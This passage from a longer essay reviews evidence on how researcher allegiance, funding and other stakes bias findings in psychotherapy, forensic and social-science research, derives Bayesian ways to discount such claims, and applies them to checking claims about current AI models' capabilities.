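Allegiance also seems to matter less for established methods. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the most thoroughly tested talking therapy, the ratio was only 1.07 (0.85 to 1.34). Maddox and Berle describe a 1995 reanalysis of cognitive therapy for depression by Gaffan and colleagues, in which allegiance predicted half the variation in outcomes in studies before 1987 but had no strong effect in later ones. Newer therapies look more vulnerable. Goldberg and Tucker (2020), in *Allegiance effects in mindfulness-based interventions for psychiatric disorders*, re-examined 60 comparisons in which mindfulness beat other psychological treatments by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. Maddox and Berle report that mindfulness had no such advantage when the researchers had no allegiance or a balanced one.

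Maddox and Berle found no clear effect of allegiance in trials of cognitive processing therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In the 17 trials that compared it with another active treatment, each extra point of allegiance was associated with an increase of 0.07 standard deviations in the therapy's advantage, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.19. They conclude that there is no evidence that allegiance has biased this literature.

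That conclusion is fair, but the study could not rule out a substantial bias. On average, researchers' allegiance favoured cognitive processing therapy by 0.88 points, and the trial results favoured it by 0.25 standard deviations. Allegiance would explain about a quarter of that advantage in results at the best estimate, two-thirds at the top of the interval, and none at the bottom. Many reports also left out how much training each side had received, and the coders scored missing information as zero, which would tend to hide differences between trials.

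One trial tested the effect of allegiance more directly by running the same comparison at two sites whose researchers had different allegiances. Maddox and Berle report that Wilson and colleagues (2011) found no difference between the sites' outcomes. A single trial cannot overturn the average, but it shows that allegiance need not affect the result.

### Do researchers favour treatments because they work?

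A correlation between allegiance and results does not prove bias. Researchers may favour a therapy because they have seen it work, in which case even perfectly run trials would come out in its favour. An AI researcher who joined a language-model company after watching the models improve could make the same defence. If this reverse causation explained the whole correlation, a listener would have no reason to discount anyone's claims because of their allegiance.

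Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested whether allegiance predicts results only because researchers favor the better treatment. They analyzed 29 direct comparisons, from 20 studies, between versions of trauma-focused therapy for PTSD, which they chose because these treatments work equally well. Allegiance still explained 12% of the variance in outcomes, which it should not have done if it only reflected which treatment was better.

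This is good evidence against the objection in its pure form, but the test depends on the therapies being equally effective. The results varied little, which supports that assumption but also means that allegiance explained 12% of a small variation. A team that has practised one version for years may also deliver it better than the alternative. Its patients would then really improve more, and its report would be accurate about that team but misleading about how well the therapy works when others deliver it.

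In *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, Munder, Gerger and colleagues (2011) studied 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or PTSD. They rated the methods of each comparison, including whether researchers had assigned patients at random, how many patients each therapist saw, and whether the two therapies were matched on things like the attention patients got. Allegiance predicted the results more strongly when the methods were poor. If allegiance predicted results only because researchers favor therapies that work better, there would be no obvious reason for better methods to weaken the link.

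They also found that the "conceptual quality" of the treatments, meaning how well founded each one was as a therapy, explained part of the link. Allegiant researchers tended to compare their own therapy with a less credible one. Their therapy may really have been better than that one without being better than a serious rival.

Dragioti and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared studies that checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as intended with studies that didn't. The ratio was 0.99 (0.62 to 1.56) with the check and 1.54 (1.01 to 2.35) without it. These intervals overlap, but in a separate analysis, this check was also the only feature that helped explain why the ratio varied. General study quality, including random assignment and missing data, made no clear difference, just as it had not explained the gap in drug trials. A reader who wants to detect allegiance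 should probably focus less on a study's general quality and more on whether the rival was tested fairly.

Given the mixed evidence, Maddox and Berle warn that if allegiance biases only some trials, correcting all of them by the same amount will introduce errors into the rest.

### A randomised experiment on experts

The best way to separate selection from distortion is to assign people to a side at random. It is hard to assign a scientist a lifelong theory, but the psychologists Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini randomly assigned expert witnesses to a side in a court case.

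In real cases, experts on opposing sides gave the same offenders different scores, each in the direction that helped their own side. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that being hired may have changed the experts' judgement, or lawyers may have hired people who already agreed with them.

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) reports an experiment on 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists who were paid to assess sex offenders. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the deception. The experts received free training on two common assessment tools and returned three weeks later for what they thought was paid work on a large legal case, at $100 per file. A retired lawyer met them for about 15 minutes, posing as part of the prosecution to half of them and part of the defence to the rest.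 Everyone then scored the same three main files, and some scored a fourth. Only four of the 108 guessed that they were being deceived.

On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which has a maximum score of 40, the prosecution's experts scored all three main offenders about three points higher than the defence's did. The largest difference in the experiment was d = 0.85, where d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within a group. If scores follow bell curves, a d of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

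Large disagreements were also common. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. Six points can matter a great deal in court, where a score of 30 or more is usually taken as a sign of danger.

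The effect was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99, which Palo Alto University describes as more structured and less dependent on subjective judgement. This suggests that a stake in the outcome has more influence when the evidence is more open to interpretation. Whether a language model "understands" what it writes is at least as open to interpretation as a psychopathy score, and much more so than the number of programming problems it solved.

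Experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders did not explain the differences. Murrie points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert was biased. But few seem to have suspected themselves. Pacific Standard reports that when the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to bias, public employees named private practitioners, older experts named younger ones, and newcomers named experienced experts. A researcher's sincere assurance that their stake has not affected them is therefore weak evidence.

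The experiment shows that taking a side can distort experts' judgement even when they did not choose the side. Its figure does not apply directly to researchers, because these experts had been on their side for less than a day and their fee did not depend on the score. A researcher defending a life's work has far more to lose, but also has critics who will check the work, and nobody knows which difference matters more.

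### Seventy-one teams and one set of data

Social scientists have tried to measure the effect of political views on research in a similar way. Nate Breznau and two colleagues gave 158 researchers in 71 teams the same survey data and the same question, whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before they began, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In their original paper, the organisers concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences.

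Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the results and disagreed. They found that, on average, pro-immigration teams reported a more positive effect of immigration on support for social programmes, and anti-immigration teams a more negative one. The adjusted gap was 0.085 (standard error 0.031), about the distance from the 16th percentile of all the estimates to the 63rd. Five analytical choices accounted for roughly two-thirds of the gap. They included which countries to include and whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as yearly arrivals. They argue that the original analysis missed the effect because it held such choices constant, even though ideology influenced the results through them.

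That argument is reasonable, but the finding was never strong. Only nine teams counted as anti-immigration, and political views were not randomly assigned. The raw averages were also close, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The gap became large only after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines. They defend the adjustment by arguing that training in sociology or economics can affect both a person's politics and their choice of methods.

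Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced the result to what they call a coding error in that adjustment. The statistical model had a separate constant for each category of discipline, and four of the categories contained only one team. A constant for a single team absorbs that team's result, so the team doesn't affect the estimate for ideology. Those four teams had supplied 80 estimates that contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories so that these teams affected the estimate, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. According to the newsletter post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, 81 of the 84 versions of the analysis they tried showed no significant effect. The other three were the original and two close variants.

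Borjas and Breznau had also tested many versions, and 88% of their 883 showed an effect at the 10% significance level. Two pairs of researchers had therefore run many defensible analyses on the same data and reached opposite conclusions, which is the kind of disagreement the experiment was meant to study. Testing many versions does not resolve the disagreement if every version on one side's list shares the disputed choice.

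In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau say that the charge of a coding error is false and that their conclusions need no correction. In another version of the reply, they point out that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one unreliable, which suggests that the critics may be biased too. People who check studies may also choose ones that already look doubtful. Either way, the critics' record has no bearing on whether four teams dropped out of the estimate, which other researchers can check by rerunning the analysis.

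Whether the coding was an error or a legitimate choice, the result seems to depend on how four of 71 teams are classified, so it should carry very little weight in deciding how much to discount anyone's claims. A more basic problem, raised in a reader's comment on the newsletter post, is that the answer the study labels "pro-immigration" may not be pro-immigration. Some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for welfare programmes. Researchers with the same view of immigration could therefore want opposite results, so we can't tell from that view alone which way to adjust their findings.

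### Allegiance among the people who study allegiance

Researchers who study bias have favourite theories of their own. For their 2013 overview, Munder and colleagues recorded whether each meta-analysis's authors believed that allegiance biases results. This belief made a difference, and according to *allegiance effects*, a 2016 post on the blog Clinical Philosophy, the believers were more likely to find the effect. The post recommends that someone with different expectations repeat the overview to see whether the answer changes.

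The reverse-causation objection applies here as well. Some of these authors may have become believers because their data showed a strong effect. Others may have favoured the theory when judging what counts as allegiance. Munder's group tested such explanations against each other for the therapies, but nobody has done so here.

Munder, Heike Gerger and Jürgen Barth co-wrote all three of the Munder papers. By the time they published the overview, they had argued twice in print that allegiance is a source of bias. If they are right, their own allegiance to that view could have biased the overview, so readers should be somewhat cautious about its estimate of 0.262 and look for estimates from other groups.

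One such estimate comes from Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*. A German scientific board had decided that humanistic psychotherapy, which emphasises an empathic relationship between therapist and client, was not evidence-based. The team suspected that many of the trials behind this decision had used humanistic therapy as a weak comparison for a treatment the researchers preferred. They registered a plan to test this and examined 50 studies. Most were indeed run by researchers with no allegiance to humanistic therapy, and only about half tested a fully developed version of it.

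Allegiance nevertheless made a significant difference to only two of five outcomes, and Schünemann and colleagues reported no clear evidence for their prediction. Saying so makes their report more credible, but their results support the prediction more than their summary suggests. At the end of treatment, the rival therapies' advantage was 0.18 standard deviations smaller in studies without a clear allegiance against humanistic therapy, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.14). At follow-up, the advantage was 0.21 smaller, which was just significant (p = 0.044). The two estimates are similar, and both are close to the 0.15 implied by Dragioti's ratio, but neither is precise enough to rule out an effect near zero.

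## How to turn a stake into a discount

The drug and psychotherapy studies measured how far a stake shifts results on average. The calculation to apply that average to a single claim depends on whether the claimant offers their own word, a measured result or their colleagues' agreement. The numbers in these calculations are illustrative unless they come from a named study, and none of them describes a real person or company.

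### What one expert's word is worth

Suppose an expert knows more than the listener about whether a claim is true but sometimes gets it wrong. The expert asserts the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio of the assertion is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4.

To use the ratio, the listener turns their belief into odds. A belief of 30% is odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by a ratio of 4 gives odds of 1.71, which convert back to a belief of 1.71 ÷ 2.71, or 63%.

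Now suppose the expert has a stake in the claim. With probability c they assert it regardless of the evidence, and otherwise they follow the evidence as before. The likelihood ratio becomes

(c + 0.8(1 − c)) ÷ (c + 0.2(1 − c)).

This is a simple case of a model from Hahn, Harris and Corner's *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009). They calculate how probable a report would be from a reliable source and from an unreliable one, then average the two, weighted by how likely the source is to be reliable. Here the unreliable source always makes the claim.

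| c | Chance of asserting a true claim | Chance of asserting a false claim | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 40% | 2.1 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 92% | 1.07 | 31% |

At c = 0.5 the assertion raises the listener's belief by 9 percentage points instead of 33. The discount is nearly three-quarters, even though the expert still follows the evidence half the time. The discount is this large because the stake triples the chance of a false assertion, from 20% to 60%, but barely changes the chance of a true one.

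Greater expertise can only partly make up for this. Even if the expert never made an honest mistake, the likelihood ratio would be 1 ÷ c. At c = 0.5 the ratio is 2, which raises a belief of 30% to only 46%. Hahn and colleagues make the more general point that a partly reliable source can change a listener's belief only so far, however strong the evidence it reports.

As c approaches 1, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1 and the assertion becomes worthless as evidence. The ratio never falls below 1, so the assertion never becomes evidence against the claim. It would do so only if the expert made the claim more often when it was false than when it was true, as a habitual liar might. Someone who simply gains from being believed has no reason to do that, because they gain whether the claim is true or false.

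People seem to reason roughly like this without calculating. Hahn and colleagues asked 97 students how convincing they found various short arguments. In one, a speaker said a drug was safe because one experiment, or fifty in other versions, had found no side effects. The speaker had read this in either the journal Science or a circular email. Across the arguments, stronger evidence raised the ratings more when the source was reliable. The experiment tested only the direction of this pattern, so the students may have discounted the unreliable sources by the wrong amount.

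### Concessions against interest

A concession against interest is a statement that would harm the speaker's interests if others believed it. In the model above, an expert with a stake in a claim denies it only when they are following the evidence. The chance of a denial is 0.2(1 − c) if the claim is true and 0.8(1 − c) if it is false. The (1 − c) cancels, so the likelihood ratio is 0.25 whatever the value of c, and a belief of 30% falls to 10%. If the founder of a world-model company says that language models now handle some spatial task well, that is as strong evidence as the same statement from an equally expert neutral observer.

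American courts use the same idea. They normally exclude hearsay, but Rule 804 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for an unavailable witness's statement if it was so damaging to the witness's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it "only if the person believed it to be true".

Some models give a concession more weight than a neutral expert's statement. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied newspapers that endorse presidential candidates. In their model, a newspaper receives imperfect information about which candidate is better, and endorses the Democrat if the information is favourable enough to pass a threshold. A left-leaning paper has a low threshold and a right-leaning paper has a high one. The credibility of an endorsement of the Democrat is

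φ(p) ÷ (1 − Φ(p)),

where p is the threshold in standard deviations, φ is the height of the bell curve at that point and Φ is the share of the curve below it. For a left-leaning paper with p = −1, this comes to 0.29. For a neutral paper with p = 0 it is 0.80, and for a right-leaning paper with p = 1 it is 1.53. The right-leaning paper's endorsement should therefore move a reader nearly twice as much as the neutral paper's, because only very favourable information would have persuaded it. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies a similar argument by Calvert to foreign policy, where a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can warn a leader of dangers that a neutral adviser's could not.

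Knight and Chiang compared the voting intentions of readers surveyed before and after their newspaper's endorsement in the 2000 and 2004 elections. Predictable endorsements, such as The New York Times's support for Al Gore, persuaded less than 1% of readers to switch (Brown University, 2011). Surprising ones persuaded up to 3% (The Brown Daily Herald, *Surprising endorsements affect election, study shows*, 2008). Readers evidently discount for bias, though the study can't show that they discount by the right amount.

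A concession deserves more weight than a neutral expert's statement if the speaker's stake makes them demand stronger evidence before conceding, but only the same weight if the stake sometimes makes them ignore the evidence. People also concede points to appear fair, which makes a concession weaker evidence. Suppose that, whatever the evidence, an expert asserts a claim half the time and concedes it is wrong a tenth of the time, and that they follow the evidence the rest of the time. Their concession would lower a 30% belief in the claim to 16%, while a neutral expert's would lower it to 10%.

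A listener should therefore ask how much the concession weakens the speaker's position. A critic whose argument is about robots loses nothing by admitting that language models write good emails, and a company loses little by admitting a fault its customers have already found.

### How to estimate c

The best guide to c is how often the speaker has made similar claims when they were false. If that share is f, then f = c + 0.2(1 − c), so c = (f − 0.2) ÷ 0.8. Suppose the favourable answer to ten past questions about a company's products proved wrong, and the company had given that answer to six of them. Then f is 0.6 and c is 0.5. With only ten cases, however, the 95% interval for f runs from about 0.26 to 0.88, so c could range from 0.08 to 0.85 and the listener's final belief from 57% to 32%.

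Comparing groups with opposing stakes is another way to estimate c. Heres and colleagues found that 27 of 30 company-funded abstracts favoured the sponsor's antipsychotic. If each sponsor's drug was really better half the time, and honest abstracts had the same error rates as the expert above, then 0.9 = c + 0.5(1 − c), so c is 0.8. A reader who thought a sponsor's drug had a 50% chance of being better should then raise that to only 53% after learning that the abstract favoured it. The true c may be lower if the companies mainly paid for trials they expected to win.

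A listener without a track record to consult can ask how confidently they could have predicted the claim from the speaker's position alone. Knight and Chiang did something similar when they estimated each newspaper's leaning from its owner and its readers' preferences. That confidence is an upper limit on c, since a person may make a predictable claim because they believe it. What they said before they had the stake can help show whether they do.

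The same speaker can have a different c for each claim. It should be low for a precise claim that others will soon check and higher for a vague one. Similarly, the side that hired the forensic experts affected their scores more on the test that left more to judgement. The estimate of c need not be exact. If c is between 0.3 and 0.7, the final belief in the example is between 46% and 35%, and many decisions would be the same at either figure.

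### Correcting a measured result

When a claimant reports a measurement, the listener can correct the number itself. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) describes how to do this in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. The analyst subtracts the expected bias from each study's result and widens its margin of error, because the exact size of the bias is unknown. Studies with very uncertain biases therefore get less weight in the combined result, but the analyst doesn't have to exclude them.

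Turner and colleagues tried the method on eight studies of anti-D, an injection that prevents some pregnant women from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of the studies was a randomised trial, and several compared treated women with women from earlier years. The team first wrote down the question they wanted to answer and an ideal version of each study. Four assessors then estimated, for each flaw separately, what effect it might create even if the injection did nothing. They gave each estimate as a range they thought was twice as likely to contain the true figure as to miss it.

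Before the correction, the injection appeared to cut the odds of developing antibodies to 0.28 of what they would otherwise have been (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46). Afterwards the figure was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The estimated benefit grew slightly because some flaws had made the injection look weaker than it was. For example, one study gave a single dose where the planned policy had two. The main change was that the variance almost tripled. The correction affected the largest study most, because a large study has little random error but can be just as biased as a small one.

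The same steps work for a single result. Suppose a company reports that its product beats a rival by 0.52 standard deviations. In the drug trials Oostrom studied, sponsorship added 0.17 to an average lead of 0.35. If the same bias applies here, the corrected lead is 0.52 − 0.17, or 0.35.

If a stake inflates a result by a fraction g, the listener should remove g ÷ (1 + g) of the reported result. The reported lead of 0.52 is 49% larger than the corrected lead of 0.35, so the listener should remove 0.17 ÷ 0.52, or about a third. Taking off 49% would subtract too much and give 0.27, because the 49% is a share of the smaller, corrected lead. Removing half would be right only if the stake had doubled the result.

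The next step is to widen the margin of error, because the bias in any one study could be well above or below the average of 0.17. Turner and colleagues point out that published research on bias had reported only averages and not measured how much the bias varies between studies, so the listener has to guess. Suppose the company's result has a standard error of 0.10, which gives a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.72. If the standard deviation of the bias is 0.15, the standard error rises to √(0.10² + 0.15²), or 0.18, and the corrected lead of 0.35 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.70.

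Now suppose an independent study of the same product finds a lead of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.12. The usual way to combine two results is to weight each by 1 divided by its squared standard error. The company's study gets a weight of about 31 and the independent one about 69, so the combined lead is

(31 × 0.35 + 69 × 0.20) ÷ 100 = 0.25,

with an interval of 0.05 to 0.44. Without any correction, the company's study would have had the greater weight and the combined lead would have been 0.39. If the listener had ignored the company's study altogether, the lead would have been 0.20, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.44. The biased study is therefore still useful, because it narrows the interval enough to exclude zero.

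Subtracting 0.17 assumes that the bias is the same size whatever the true effect, which Turner and colleagues call an additive bias. They treat other biases as proportional, meaning they grow with the effect. The choice matters most for small results. If the company had reported a lead of 0.10, subtracting 0.17 would give −0.07, and the product would appear worse than its rival. Removing a third would give 0.07. When it isn't clear which kind of bias applies, a careful listener would calculate both discounts.

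Further studies with the same bias soon add little information. *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors* (Welton, Ades and colleagues, 2009) derives limits on how much can be learned from studies at high risk of bias. In the example, if all the company's studies share one unknown bias with a standard deviation of 0.15, even a hundred of them cannot bring the standard error below 0.15. The single independent study, with a standard error of 0.12, would be more informative than all of them together.

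### Ten experts from the same camp

Opinions behave in a similar way. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a group of experts who tend to make the same errors is equivalent to a smaller group of independent ones. If n equally accurate experts each give an estimate, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, they are worth

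n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. The formula follows from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n, but errors that the experts share do not cancel out.

Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. The total cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, so a thousand such experts would count as slightly less than two. An eleventh expert from the same camp adds less than 0.02 of an independent expert, while an expert whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds one. At a correlation of 0.1, the original ten would count as 5.3.

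The formula is for numerical estimates, but it is also a rough guide to treating a group that agrees on a yes-or-no claim. Suppose ten experts have the same stake and each one's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, as in the table at c = 0.5. If they were independent, their combined ratio would be 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and a belief of 30% would rise to 96%. If they are worth only 1.8 independent experts, the combined ratio is about 2.1 and the belief rises to 47%.

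Experts can make the same errors even when they have no stake. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. To estimate r, a listener can ask how much the experts have in common, such as an employer, a teacher, a funder or a set of unpublished results. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) found in experiments that people's direct estimates of a correlation varied less than estimates derived by other methods, and that averaging several methods could improve the result.

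### How physicians treat industry funding

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how working doctors discount trial results based on who funded them. According to NEJM Clinician, 269 American specialists in internal medicine each read summaries of three trials of imaginary drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial's methods and its stated funding. Each summary either named the funder, as a drug company with financial ties to the lead author or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention one.

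The doctors recognised good methods and gave them more weight, but they also discounted trials funded by companies. According to MDedge's *Just Say No to Industry-Sponsored Studies?*, they said they would be 32% less likely to prescribe a drug tested in a company-funded trial than one tested in a trial with no stated funding. This was almost as large as the 36% reduction for poor methods compared with medium-quality ones. They were about half as inclined to prescribe after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. The funding discount was similar for rigorous and weak trials.

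This troubled Kesselheim's team, who thought that a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012). An editorial in the same journal, titled "Believe the data", also objected to the discount. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* defends it. A reader can't tell from a summary whether the company withheld data, left other trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter. If these problems are more common in company-funded research, it is rational to discount that research, though how much is unclear.

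The defence is convincing, because the standard quality checks did not explain the industry bias that Lundh and colleagues found. Good methods are therefore not enough to remove the discount, but they should reduce it when they address the specific way a sponsor could have influenced the result, as registration does for unpublished trials.

Other experiments found little or no discount. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) sent Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented antipsychotic trial. The 395 who completed the survey rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10 when it disclosed company funding and 4.76 when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet they strongly agreed that companies can influence study results, scoring this 8 out of 10 on average. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*,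 Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) used summaries of 75 real trials and found no clear effect on the confidence of 354 French general practitioners, but they had designed the study to detect only a large effect.

Doctors who read about the same kind of funding thus applied discounts ranging from heavy to none. The Dutch result also suggests that people can believe that a bias exists in general and still fail to allow for it in a particular case. Writing down even a rough value for c or the expected bias helps prevent this.

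### Ways to discount too much

One common error is to count the same stake twice. Oostrom's 0.17 already includes the effect of unpublished trials, which may account for most of it, so a reader who subtracts 0.17 and then deducts more for publication bias is counting that bias twice. Money and allegiance also overlap. A company's scientists usually believe in the drug, so the 0.17 probably includes some of their allegiance already. Dragioti's estimate for allegiance was equivalent to about 0.15 standard deviations, and a listener who subtracts both figures from 0.52 to get 0.20 is probably counting some allegiance twice. Similarly, a value of c based on someone's record covers all their motives together and needs no additions for their shares, reputation or worldview.

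Another error is to discount only one side, which can make the same two statements seem to favor whichever side was not discounted. Suppose a company makes a claim and a rival denies it, and both have equal expertise and a c of 0.5. The likelihood ratios are 1.5 and 1 ÷ 1.5, which cancel, so a listener who began at 30% should stay there. If the listener discounts only the company, the rival's denial keeps its full ratio of 0.25 and belief falls to 14%. If the listener discounts only the rival, belief rises to 53%.

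Treating both sides alike means asking the same questions about each, though the answers may differ. An independent academic may well have a lower c than a chief executive, but The Incidental Economist warns against assuming that other funders have no interests. Listeners can have stakes too. In the Dutch study, psychiatrists who had recently received money from a drug company rated the trial 1.27 points more credible than the others did, though there were only 14 in the group that had received money.

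A claimant's stake is no reason to discount evidence that doesn't depend on the claimant's honesty. Suppose an independent group checks a company's claim with a test that confirms 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19, so it raises a listener's confidence in the claim from 30% to 89%, whatever the company's stake. The stake still matters for anything the test didn't cover, such as whether the company chose a task that makes its product look good or whether success on that task means what the company says it means.

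Finally, people are tempted to choose the discount after seeing the result, and to worry more about a stake when they dislike the conclusion. Turner and colleagues say assessors should not base their estimate of an additive bias on the size of the effect a study found, and suggest hiding the results from assessors where possible. Someone reading a single claim can at least choose c before looking at the speaker's conclusion.

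### From medicine to AI

The medical figures give only a starting range for claims about AI, because the bias varies a great deal even within medicine. Oostrom's estimate was about 0.07 for trials published after journals began to require registration, and 0.25 for pairs of drugs that only companies had tested. These are roughly one sixth and a little under one half of the reported lead. When a measured result favours the person reporting it and nobody else has checked it, a reasonable first step is to discount the reported lead by about one third, and to try one sixth and one half as alternatives.

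The listener should then adjust the figure to the case. Turner and colleagues recommend this even within medicine, where assessors can start with a general estimate of a bias and adjust it for how serious the problem is in each study. They add that general research is unlikely to help when a study measured something different from what the reader wants to know. This matters for AI because test tasks often differ from the work a buyer or government cares about.

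Some features of AI research should make the bias smaller. A computer can mark many tests automatically, whereas doctors judge psychiatric symptoms partly by impression. Outsiders can also repeat a test on a public model within days, while repeating a drug trial takes years. Other features should make the bias larger. A developer can test a model many times under different conditions and publish only the best score, at a tiny fraction of the cost of extra drug trials. Developers also know things about unreleased models that outsiders cannot check. It is hard to say which features matter more, because AI research has no equivalent of Oostrom's hundreds of trials in which different funders tested the same products.

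The units don't transfer either. Oostrom's 0.17 is in standard deviations of results such as patients' symptom scores, which have no equivalent on a programming test. Taking a third off a raw score can also be absurd. If a company reports that its model solved 90% of a set of problems, few people would conclude that it really solved 60%. It makes more sense to correct the model's lead over the comparator, meaning the rival model or method the company tested it against. If the comparator solved 75%, the reported lead is 15 points and the corrected lead is about 10.

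When a critic reports that a model failed, the correction raises the estimate of the model's ability, since the critic's stake would tend to make the model look worse than it is. The evidence from medical trials provides less guidance here, because it mostly measures how far sponsors exaggerate their own product's success rather than how far opponents exaggerate its failure. Oostrom's larger estimate for drugs that only rival companies had tested suggests that opponents exaggerate too, but it does not separate their exaggeration from that of sponsors.

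The medical figures are least useful for forecasts. Bias in a trial report can distort a result that already exists, but a prediction about AGI has no result yet, so subtracting a third from the number of years in it would be meaningless. Only the calculations for testimony and agreement apply to such a claim, with c and r taken from the forecaster's own record and connections.

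## How to check a claim about what current models can or cannot do

A discount applies only to the part of a claim that a listener has to take on trust. Claims about current AI models often require little trust, because most of the models are on sale, many of the tests are public, and other researchers tend to repeat striking results within months. It makes sense to check first and discount afterwards, in six steps.

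1. Restate the claim with a model, a date and a budget. "Language models cannot plan" is too vague to test. "In June 2025, this model failed this puzzle when it had one attempt and no tools" is specific enough.
2. Decide what kind of claim it is. The claimant may mean that a model can do something, that it cannot, that it does it better than a rival, or that it does it by a certain mechanism, such as reasoning instead of recalling an answer.
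3. Inspect the comparator and the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, time and computing budget used to bring out what a model can do. A developer is tempted to choose a weak comparator and spend heavily on elicitation, and a critic is tempted to do the reverse.
4. Look for unreported runs. A score means less if the claimant tried twenty versions and published one.
5. Look for later models and outside replications. A true report about last year's models may be false of this year's.
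6. Discount only what is left on trust.

### Why one success counts for more than one failure

Someone who says that a model cannot do a task is ruling out success under every prompt, tool and budget that the claim allows. One genuine success within those terms refutes the claim, but even a long run of failures doesn't prove it. If a model fails 25 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 11%, because a model with that rate would fail all 25 attempts about 5% of the time. Repeating the test with the same prompt also doesn't show whether a better prompt would have worked.

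Better elicitation can greatly raise a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for one model on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, used two harnesses (the software that shows a game to the model and passes back its moves). With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it had written for itself, and it scored 62.7%. The other harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the model scored 98.6% at the same effort setting. A critic who had seen only the lower score might have attributed the 37-point shortfall from a perfect score to a limit of the model.

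A check should also establish whether the model succeeded by using the ability in question. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that any task specified precisely enough to be a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise for, so a model can do well without gaining the underlying ability. A model can also find a shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the model had apparently found a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. This success refutes the claim that no model can solve the problem, but it is weak evidence that the model could have done the skipped mathematics.

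One success does not show that a model is reliable. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved six of the 48 hardest problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. "Can solve eight" and "usually solves six" are both fair descriptions, and a company will prefer to report the first.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which makes the best-known recent claim about the limits of language models. They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. The team suspected that models had already seen many standard mathematics problems in training, so they used four puzzles whose size they could adjust.

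In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks. The team gave models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

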